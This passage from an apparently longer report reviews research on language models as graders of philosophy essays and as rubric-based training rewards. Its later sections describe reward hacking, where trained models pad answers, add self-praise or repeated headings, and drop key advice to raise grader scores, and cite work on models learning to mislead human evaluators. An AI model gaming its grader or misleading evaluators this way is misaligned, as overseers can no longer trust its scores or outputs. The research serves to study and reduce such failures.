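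On two of the ten questions, the experts' most popular choice was one of the model's answers. One of these questions was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose a model-generated answer, according to which some robots already have them. Only five chose Dennett's answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby.

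Schwitzgebel explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (The Splintered Mind, 2025) why experts on Dennett chose an imitation of his answer over the real one. For most of his career, Dennett held that a chess-playing machine has beliefs if we can predict its moves by treating it as having them, but he became more skeptical about AI late in life. Because the experts knew his work well, they picked the answer that fitted most of it, which was the imitation. A grader who judges essays by their resemblance to good past work could make the same mistake with a writer who has moved on from it.

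The experiment doesn't show that experts can't recognize insight, because nobody asked them which answer was best. Some of Dennett's short answers may not have contained an insight, and the model's answers may have repeated some of his insights, which would make them insightful but not original.

### Later tests with philosophers as judges

Meng and colleagues had philosophy PhDs, professors and an OpenAI model answer questions every year from 2023 to 2025. The philosophy students and scholars who had written the rubric scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. In 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 and the human experts 3.45. In 2025, GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 and the experts 3.91. GPT-4.5 scored higher than the experts on every criterion, including depth (4.1 to 3.7) and originality (3.8 to 3.6).

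In interviews, participants denied that AI could think originally. One said that its syntheses combined concepts that rarely appear together, which sounded novel but led nowhere. Meng and colleagues see a paradox between these comments and the model's higher originality scores, and suggest that the rubric may not measure what philosophers value. A halo effect from well-organized prose could be a simpler explanation, since the model's lead was largest on coherence (0.7) and smallest on originality (0.2). The rubric also gives 3 for connecting existing views in a meaningful way, so neither average is far above the mark for a competent synthesis. The study began with only 16 graders, many of them students, and reports no figures for how well they agreed.

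Experts in other fields also prefer model-written answers in blind tests. In an experiment described by the University of Copenhagen (2026), 16 US law professors made 2,918 comparisons between answers by models and by other professors, and preferred the models' answers about 75% of the time. The answers were short and written for students in contracts courses, where a clear explanation is probably worth more than a new idea.

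The *AI Philosophy Competition* should provide evidence on whole essays. Entrants could submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) describes the judges as good but notes that they lean toward technical areas, where models might do better. The winning essays will show what these judges admire in AI philosophy. But unless the organizers mix in some unpublished essays by people, the results won't show whether the judges find human work more original.

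### Model graders and novelty

Most studies of how models judge novelty use scientific ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) started from published computer science papers and had models propose research questions based on the same earlier literature. Model judges rated these questions as more novel than the papers' own, and their preference grew when they scored both together. Experts preferred the papers' questions and found many of the generated ones narrow or tied too closely to one source. When judging whether a question was non-obvious, experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, while agreement between people and models was as low as 22%.

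The scoring favored the generated questions because it compared the best of five with a single question from the paper. A judge ranking all six at random would put a generated question first five times in six. But this doesn't explain why people and models disagreed. A preference for model-written prose probably doesn't explain it either, because a model had also worded the papers' questions. The judges may have mistaken narrowness for novelty. For example, "Does Gettier's argument work for beliefs about next Tuesday?" could be a new question, but probably only because it's too narrow for anyone to have thought it worth asking.

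*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared model judges with 25,139 expert ratings and found that the models' novelty ratings tracked the experts' only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave model-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. For DeepSeek-R1, the averages were 7.30 and 6.20. Models did somewhat better when they compared two ideas, getting 53% to 61% right, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

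Other results are better. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) had two people compare a model's research proposals with the real ones. GPT-5.1 agreed with them about which was more original roughly 72% of the time, though on only about 60 judgments. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which is about coherent ideas that researchers are unlikely to reach, a model compared pairs of research reports on general quality. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. In the InsightPro study, GPT-6 Astra's ratings of research ideas correlated with experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts.

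This last result comes from a much newer model than most of the others, so models may have become better judges. But AI systems produced all the reports in *The Alien Space of Science*, and apparently the ideas in the InsightPro study too. A judge could rank them accurately against each other and still favor any of them over a person's idea. In a class where only some students use AI to write, that preference could give those students higher marks for originality.

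### Requirements that a rubric can list

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an expert's judgment a detailed rubric can capture. Scientists proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. AI agents wrote the follow-up papers, and GPT-6 Astra graded them with rubrics based on those conditions. The scientists then read some of these papers without knowing which agent had written them, and the researchers split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms.

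| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because all 135 papers in the benchmark failed to meet the scientists' conditions. A grader that was always harsh would also have agreed with most of the criticisms. In the last row, the rubric covered and matched fewer than half of the criticisms.

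One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" or guide the reader through the findings. Another objected that a paper summarized earlier work without showing how that work had motivated its own approach. Two rubric items covered this, and the grader rated the paper highly on both because it compared its method with many earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but they didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

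One philosophy student might only summarize Plato, Russell and Gettier in turn, while another shows how the failure of each definition of knowledge suggests the next. Both would get full credit for the rubric item "Discusses relevant literature." Lee and colleagues don't intend their rubrics to measure this sort of merit, and leave judging it to experts.

### What training on past text might do

Language models learn to predict existing text, so their answers tend to reflect the views that are common in it. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) calls them "primarily retrospective" for this reason, though it adds that access to newer texts may reduce the problem. A model trained only on philosophy written before 1963 would have learned from respected authors who defined knowledge as true belief held for good reasons. If it graded essays by how well they agreed with those authors, it might have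 marked down Gettier's counterexamples as misunderstandings of the definition.

But predicting a text and judging it are different tasks. The best models can follow a syllogism to an unbelievable conclusion, so they might also follow an argument that few people have made. And in the studies of research ideas, models mostly overrated novelty. They could still undervalue original ideas if they reward ideas that merely sound new. The results of Sinhahajari and colleagues fit this explanation because the models preferred the generated questions to ones that had led to published research.

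A language model's broad training should help it detect ideas that aren't new. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), every current language model encodes a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature. No instructor has read more than a small part of that literature. A model could therefore detect that a student's apparently new objection appeared in a forgotten 1974 paper.

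The instructor would still need to check that the paper exists. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) warns that general chatbots may draw on odd or even imaginary sources, and reports that one specialized search tool seemed to have access to little philosophy. The instructor could reasonably borrow a procedure from Liu and colleagues, who told their idea-generating agents to search for earlier work in at least three different wordings and read the closest sources. Finding the same argument in a real paper shows that it isn't new to the field, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it is new, because an earlier author may have used different terms.

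Models are also better at checking which sources an author covers than at judging what the author has done with them. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a Qwen model's scores for literature reviews' coverage of the expected papers correlated at 0.552 with experts' scores, but the model had difficulty judging whether the reviews supported their claims. Experts ranked the human reviews first, while the model ranked them far below GPT-5.2's.

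### The hidden-argument test

A more direct test is to hide historically important short arguments among competent imitations and see whether graders pick them out. Here are two arguments about knowledge:

> Ana looks at the station clock, which has always been right, and believes it is three. It is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet she doesn't know the time. So a true belief held for a good reason isn't always knowledge.

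> Ana looks at a shop-window clock that is usually wrong and believes that it is three. It is three, but she has no good reason to trust the clock. Her belief is true, yet she doesn't know the time. So a true belief isn't always knowledge.

The first passage makes Gettier's point and the second makes Plato's. They are about equally clear and both conclusions are right, so a reader who knew nothing about the debate might well give them the same mark. Graders should therefore first get a short summary of what philosophers believed at the time. For this pair, the summary would be that knowledge requires more than true belief, and that a good reason is widely thought to be the missing part.

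The prediction market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* describes a similar design. Each judge reads three unfamiliar ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and one by an AI, then ranks the four by how impressive they are. For testing graders, sets of one important argument and four imitations would be better. A grader who guessed would find the important argument 20% of the time, as in the Dennett experiment, and would find 11 or more in 30 sets only about 3% of the time.

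The main difficulty is that a model may recognize an argument from its training data. Every current model was trained on text about Gettier, and changing the names and the clock in a Gettier case probably won't disguise it. A tester could ask the model in a separate chat who first made each argument, and leave out the sets where it answers correctly. This would remove most famous arguments, so the test needs less familiar ones that specialists consider important, perhaps from neglected traditions or from papers published after the model's training ended. Human graders should also say which arguments they recognize.

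One person should edit all five texts in a set to the same length and style, because otherwise a grader could pick out the original by its old-fashioned prose. At least one imitation should be bold but empty, like the spliced concepts that Meng's participant complained about. Without one, a grader who always chose the strangest argument might score very well.

An argument's fame is also an imperfect measure of its importance. Some arguments became famous partly because of who made them or when, and an imitation might occasionally be better than the original. Before using a set, the tester could ask a few specialists in the debate whether the original is the most important argument in the set, and drop the set if they disagree. Philosophers from other specialties could then take the same test as the model. If they find the important argument in 15 of the 30 sets and the model finds it in 14,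 the model's misses are a poor reason to prefer a human grader.

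## Using a rubric as a training reward

A developer can use a model grader to train a second model to write. The second model writes several drafts, the grader scores each one against a rubric, and training makes the second model more likely to write like its higher-scoring drafts. In a study of research plans, human experts usually preferred the trained model's work. But apparently nobody has published a test of this method on philosophical arguments using criteria that philosophers checked. The closest study, on moral dilemmas, found no improvement in the model's moral judgment.

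### The training loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions in medicine and science. For each question, their loop works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. A model grader, GPT-4o mini, checks each answer against criteria written for that question.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
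4. The program compares each answer's score with the average of the 16, then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average ones less probable.

The score from the third step is the rubric reward:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The comparison in the last step produces a number called the advantage. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that Gunjal and colleagues also used:

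Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training reinforces a draft with a positive advantage and discourages one with a negative advantage.

Suppose a model writes four drafts of an essay on whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken. All four mention the strongest objection, that one purchase makes no difference. Only draft D has a reply that would answer this objection if it were true, but the reply falsely claims that supermarkets order a replacement for every chicken they sell.

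| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis stated | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest objection named | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply meets it | 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| No false claims | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Advantage** | | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.141, so D's advantage is 0.2 / 0.141, or about 1.41. Training therefore reinforces D most, even though D contains a false claim and B and C don't. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of a draft, so the model also becomes more likely to repeat the false claim about supermarkets, which earned D its 4 points for the reply.

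A developer could try to fix this by changing the weights. If "no false claims" had a weight of 5 instead of 2, B and C would score highest, but D would still be slightly above average, so training would reinforce it a little. D falls below the average only if the weight exceeds 6. The developer could instead give 0 to any draft with a false claim. The model would then learn from B and C, whose replies fail. It might also learn to avoid bold premises, because a grader who rejects a contested premise about free will or abortion could count it as a false claim.

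A draft's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Four terrible drafts with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 would have the same advantages as the four in the table, and so would four nearly identical drafts with scores of 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61. In the second case, the model may be learning from noise in the grader's verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) avoids giving these groups the same advantages by subtracting the average score of the other drafts without dividing by the standard deviation. With this formula, D's advantage would be about 0.27 in the original group but only 0.013 in the nearly identical one.

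### Which rubrics work best in training

Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, worked worse than criteria written for each question. A philosophy department's general rubric may therefore be a poor training reward, even if it works well for instructors who know what a good answer needs.

Rubrics written by physicians were no better for training than rubrics written by a model that had seen reference answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained with the model's scored 35.9%. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. For a philosophy question, an instructor could supply a good sample essay as the reference. But the rubric might then give credit only for that essay's line of argument, as the checklist for Pryor's abortion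 argument gives none for a reply such as Thomson's.

In another version, the grader saw all the criteria and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, instead of the weights being added up. This worked slightly better overall. It is holistic scoring with a rubric, so the grader can decide that a false claim ruins draft D, but the weights it uses are hidden.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

A rubric reward for a finished essay is an outcome reward, even though a criterion such as "reply meets it" concerns the reasoning rather than the conclusion. The training program gets one number for the whole draft, with no information about which sentence earned it. A process reward scores individual steps. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), process rewards can pinpoint a mistake in the middle of a solution even if the final answer is right.

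The best-known early evidence for scoring steps comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as good, bad or neutral. They trained one grader on these labels and another on whether each solution's final answer was right. Each grader then picked the best of many solutions to new problems. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems and beat the other grader however many solutions they chose from. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers.

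These models are now very old. The researchers also deliberately didn't use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, and an earlier study of grade-school problems had found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar results. The experiment therefore showed that labels for steps can produce a better grader, but it didn't test whether a process reward produces a better writer.

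Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A ten-step solution scores about 0.60 if each step has a 95% chance of being correct. This method makes sense for a proof, where one bad step can invalidate everything after it. It would be a bad way to score many philosophy essays, because an essay with three independent arguments for its conclusion can still support that conclusion if one of them fails.

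#### Step-wise rubric rewards

Xie and colleagues did use scores for individual steps in training. They first used 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems to measure how often a single reward for the whole solution would reinforce wrong steps or discourage right ones. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

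In this method, the model writes its solution under numbered step headings. A grader decides whether the solution meets each criterion and which step the criterion applies to. The program adds up each step's credits and penalties and compares the total with those for the same-numbered step in other solutions. It then adds the result to the ordinary advantage for getting the right answer.

| | Rubric reward for the whole solution | Step-wise rubric reward |
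|---|---|---|
| Average score on six mathematics tests, 8B model | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Average score on six mathematics tests, 32B model | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Solutions with the right answer and no wrong steps, 8B model | 10 of 29 | 14 of 30 |

The gains in test scores are modest but useful, and the method did best on three of four programming tests. The last row is weaker evidence, since the difference between 10 of 29 and 14 of 30 could easily be due to chance. When two of the researchers checked the grader's work, they agreed with it 89% of the time on whether a solution met a criterion (kappa 0.76) and 81% of the time on which step was responsible.

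Xie and colleagues haven't tested the method on open-ended writing, and the outcome part of its reward requires an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes work in which combining answer checks with rubric rewards did better than using either alone. A philosophy essay has no answer key, so nothing would offset errors in the rubric scores.

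Scoring steps might not fix draft D either. The false claim and the reply to the objection are in the same sentence, so that sentence would get credit for answering the objection and a penalty for the false claim. If the credit were larger than the penalty, training would still reinforce the sentence.

### What counts as a step in a philosophy essay

The mathematics solutions had headings, but an essay isn't divided into steps. A sentence is often too small to judge, and a paragraph may contain an objection, a reply and a concession. The most sensible unit is probably a move in the argument, such as a premise, an objection or a reply. Graders would then have to agree on where each move begins and ends.

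Comparing steps that have the same number would also make little sense for essays, because the third step might be an objection in one draft and a reply in another. *FaithMed* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, instead scores each step only on the criteria relevant to it and compares it with steps taken in similar circumstances. For essays, that would mean comparing a reply with other replies to the same objection.

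#### Scoring a premise before its use is known

Suppose an essay begins, "Let us assume that every fetus is a person." A grader who has read only this sentence can judge whether it is clear, but not whether the writer needs to defend it. The premise needs a defense if the essay uses it to conclude that abortion is wrong, but not if the writer, following Thomson, grants it only for the sake of argument. A writer might also assume that pleasure is the only thing worth having to show that this leads to an absurd result. A grader who penalized every false premise as soon as it appeared would discourage that kind of argument.

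*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out a related problem in mathematics, where grading an incomplete solution can overlook what it will lead to. For essays, the obvious remedy is to wait for the finished essay and then work out which steps deserve credit.

*DRACO* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long tasks by running code, does this by asking a grader which steps caused each verdict. A step counts as a cause if removing or changing it would have altered the verdict. This rule sensibly assigns blame to both premises of Pryor's abortion argument, because rewording either one could remove the ambiguity in "person".

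The rule works less well if an essay gives two good replies to the same objection. Removing either one would leave the verdict unchanged, so neither would get credit. But *DRACO* also requires the grader to name at least one responsible step for every verdict, so the grader would have to break one of the rules. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which concerns research agents, avoids this by crediting each step for the support it adds beyond what earlier steps provided. The first reply would get credit, and the second would get credit only for anything new.

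#### Crediting charity and other virtues

Some signs of charity appear in a single step, and a grader can credit them there, as with a sentence that gives an opponent's main reason. But an essay could describe utilitarianism fairly in its second paragraph and attack a caricature of it in the fifth. A process reward might give full credit for the second paragraph, although the essay as a whole treats utilitarians unfairly. Similarly, a concession deserves little credit if the writer later argues as if they had never made it.

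These virtues depend on how the parts of an essay fit together, so it is probably better to score them on the finished text. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, make the same choice for open-ended writing. They argue that organization, support and consistency depend on relations across the whole text, so a score may not be traceable to any particular word.

The steps a model takes while revising may be easier to reward. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to find and fix problems in their own drafts. A grader gives each attempt +1 if the problem is real, the planned fix suits the rubric, and the final text carries it out. Otherwise it gets −1. These scores count only if the final text is at least as good as a reference text, which makes it harder to earn a reward with impressive reflections and a bad essay.

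The process reward could help teach a model to treat opposing views charitably. If the model identified a paragraph that attacked a caricature and rewrote it to address the real view, a grader could credit that revision. So far, though, the benefit seems small. Adding the process reward raised the 8B model's score from 82.2 to 83.8 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model scores.

### Who judged the gains

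Two more studies are relevant to philosophy. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026), in *StoicLLM*, trained small models to answer questions as a Stoic philosopher would. The table shows whether each study's results come from a judge that didn't also supply the training reward.

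| Study | What the model wrote | Grader used in training | Judge of the gains | Was the judge independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medical and scientific answers | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini for medicine; an answer key for science | Only for science |
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | A frozen copy of the untrained model | 25 human experts | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Open-ended writing | Qwen3-32B | Four human experts and several models | Yes |
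| Khan and colleagues | Stoic advice | None | Three other models | Mostly |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Arguments about moral dilemmas | The model itself | Tests of moral judgment | Yes, on the main measures |

The research plans provide the best evidence that this kind of training can improve writing that has no answer key. A model extracted research goals and criteria from published papers, and the grader scored each plan by the share of criteria it met. For 100 research goals, machine learning experts compared plans written before and after training, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the plans' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

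The experts also thought the training had made the model's plans worse in some ways. They usually found the trained model's plans less clear about what to do, and they preferred them for feasibility only 36% of the time. A philosophy department might similarly find that training produced essays with more objections and replies but a less readable argument, so its judges should rate clarity separately.

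The human ratings in *Writer-R1* are also encouraging. The average score given by four experts rose from 0.55 to 0.71 for the smaller model and from 0.59 to 0.74 for the larger one. But these gains came from the whole method, in which the models also learned from selected examples and saw a rubric before they wrote. On WritingBench, the rubric reward accounted for only about a quarter of the smaller model's improvement (0.047 out of 0.182). The experts didn't separately compare the models before and after training with the rubric reward.

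In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best rubric method improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training with a grader that gave an overall mark without criteria. The model may have learned partly to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly, because GPT-4o mini graded it in both training and testing, although the test used physicians' criteria. The 7% improvement on science questions is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key.

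#### Stoic advice and moral dilemmas

*StoicLLM* has the most philosophical subject, but it used its rubric only to test the models, not as a training reward. Khan and colleagues trained the models on pairs of answers, with a passage from Seneca or Epictetus as the better answer and a model's own attempt as the worse one. Training on 300 examples raised the best model's score from 27.8 to 30.9 out of 40, but the untrained model scored 32.2 when its prompt included a few examples.

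The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. They took no part in training, but other Claude models had written the training questions and drafted the rubric. No human expert rated the answers. The scores measure how Stoic an answer is, not how well argued it is. An answer that contradicts Stoic principles gets the lowest score, so an excellent objection to Stoicism would score badly.

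The work on moral dilemmas comes closest to training a model in philosophical argument. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each a conflict between two duties. They had Gemma-4 4B, a small open-weight model, write eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's. The model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, using a list of 15 aspects of argument quality to judge which was better, and its own verdicts provided the training reward.

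The researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better. The results on separate tests were mixed:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Cases in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct choices of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided account and slightly worse at understanding fables. No person checked whether the trained model's arguments were better, so these results don't show that learning to argue well fails to improve moral judgment. Before training, the grader did reasonably well on arguments written by people. When it gave the same verdict with a pair of arguments in either order, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time, but it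 had no stable preference for about a third of the pairs. A larger grader was much more consistent, but nobody has trained the model with it.

#### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have used a reward based on criteria validated by philosophers to train a model to write philosophical arguments, but the materials for one already exist. The Qwen grader trained on Cooper and colleagues' expert ratings could score another model's critiques during training. Philosophers could first rate the grading criteria, as experts did in Goel's study, where they judged 84% of the study's criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan.

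The test should use positions that neither the grader nor the writer saw in training. Philosophers who didn't supply any of the ratings should compare critiques from before and after training, without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons, a trained model that hadn't improved would win 60 or more only about 3% of the time. The critiques should be about equally long, and the philosophers should say which step of the losing critique fails, so that the researchers can tell whether the model has learned to argue better or only to sound better.

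## What happens when writing is optimized against a model grader

Training a model to raise a grader's score usually improves the model's writing at first. In several experiments from 2026, the score then kept rising while independent graders found that the writing had stopped improving or become worse, a problem known as reward hacking. None of the experiments used philosophy, but several of the shortcuts the models learned would probably raise a philosophy essay's score too.

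### Why selection magnifies a grader's errors

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of an essay and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that a draft's score is its quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of the 16 drafts will on average score this far above a typical one:

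1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5

The largest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2. Quality accounts for half of the variation in scores, so it accounts for half of the gain. The chosen draft is about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the other 1.25 of its gain in score is luck.

The developer still gets a better essay. With 1,000 drafts, the highest-scoring one would have a score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. Under these assumptions, choosing from more drafts never makes the essay worse, but the gap between its score and its quality keeps growing.

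Training against a model grader can make writing worse, because the model can learn to write in ways the grader overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise mostly averages out over many drafts because it doesn't consistently favor any way of writing, but bias remains. Suppose a paragraph of self-praise adds 3 points of bias and lowers true quality by 1. Few drafts would contain such a paragraph before training, but those that did would score 2 points higher, so training would make these paragraphs more common. If every draft ended up with one, the average score would rise by 2 while the average quality fell by 1.

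### What the 2026 experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases in a grader. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it with a rubric score plus a bonus for some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because they also recorded the score without the bonus, they could see when the model started exploiting the bonus. This happened in six of eight combinations of bias and task. With the bonus for self-praise, the model's score on the medical test HealthBench fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

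The model began exploiting a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began around step 116 when the bonus was for certain words, but not until step 478 when it was for self-praise. In the other two combinations the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature. Good philosophy essays often contain objections and distinctions, so a model might quickly learn to include these for credit.

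#### Credit that stronger graders reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking without planting anything. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against the same criteria. All three checkers rejected a growing share of the credit that the training grader had only just begun to give. That share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

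The undeserved credit was of three kinds, all about equally common:

- The criterion asked for several things, and the answer supplied only some of them.
- The answer never made the required point, but the grader read it in.
- The answer made a related point, and the grader accepted it instead.

A stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, gave about a seventh as much undeserved credit, in nearly the same proportions.

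Even an accurate grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding faults. Recent models tend to penalize padding, so the checkers may have penalized length too heavily, but the loss of accuracy would still be a fault.

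#### Buying back points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline. Training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage of medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but the model's score for appropriateness, on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

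The paper attributes the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. In a test before training, naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore leave out the most important advice and make up the lost points by naming relevant items without analyzing them.

#### Scores that rise and then part

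Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded their models' answers every 20 training steps with two models: GPT-4o mini, which was also the grader used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the scores from both graders rose until about step 240. The score from Claude then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer ran to the maximum length. A developer who watched only the training score would have seen steady progress, though anyone reading the answers would easily have noticed the problem.

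### Remedies and their costs

Three remedies have measured effects:

| Remedy | Effect | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a random half of the criteria at each step | Stronger grader's score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science (8B model) | No extra grading |
| Group criteria so that each group counts only if the answer meets all of it | Appropriateness after training rose from 26.0 to 36.8 | One rewrite of each rubric |
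| Attack the rubric with bad answers and repair it | Accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method | Up to seven rounds of model calls per question |

The first, rubric dropout, assumes that a model is less likely to learn a shortcut that raises its score only some of the time. It requires few resources, but dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none. Dropout also only slows the decline. On science questions, the model trained with it still lost 16.4 points from its peak. The model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the dropout model's average late in training, so a developer who could recognize that peak would do better to train without dropout and stop there. However, the peak is probably a little inflated by luck because it is the best of about 30 measurements.

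Grouping comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which also gives each group a clause naming a fault that cancels its credit. Grouping with these clauses improved both coverage and appropriateness, but appropriateness stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked about as well (36.7). Halving the maximum length barely helped (27.1), so excessive length was not the main problem.

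All-or-nothing groups can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If naming the objection, answering it and avoiding false claims form one group, none of the four drafts on factory-farmed chicken in the earlier training example earns that group's points. All four get 0.1 for stating a thesis, so training doesn't favor any of them. If only the objection and the reply form a group, draft D still gets 0.8, and training reinforces its false claim about supermarkets. When the paper put all the criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers got identical rewards, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

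The third remedy, from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to repair the rubric. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks under a rubric that only required naming Paris as the capital of France. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The study didn't measure reward hacking directly, but these models kept their lead after adjustments for length and formatting.

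Revising the rubrics helped more when the attacker wrote out bad answers. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, not much better than the 70.1% for unrevised rubrics. An instructor could use this idea without software by writing the worst essay that would get full marks under the department's rubric.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) proposes balancing the dimensions of a rubric during training and reports that this reduces hacking on chat, science and medical tasks.

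### Whether training also misleads people

The best-known evidence that such training can fool people comes from a paper that is now old, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using rewards from models that imitated human judgments. Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

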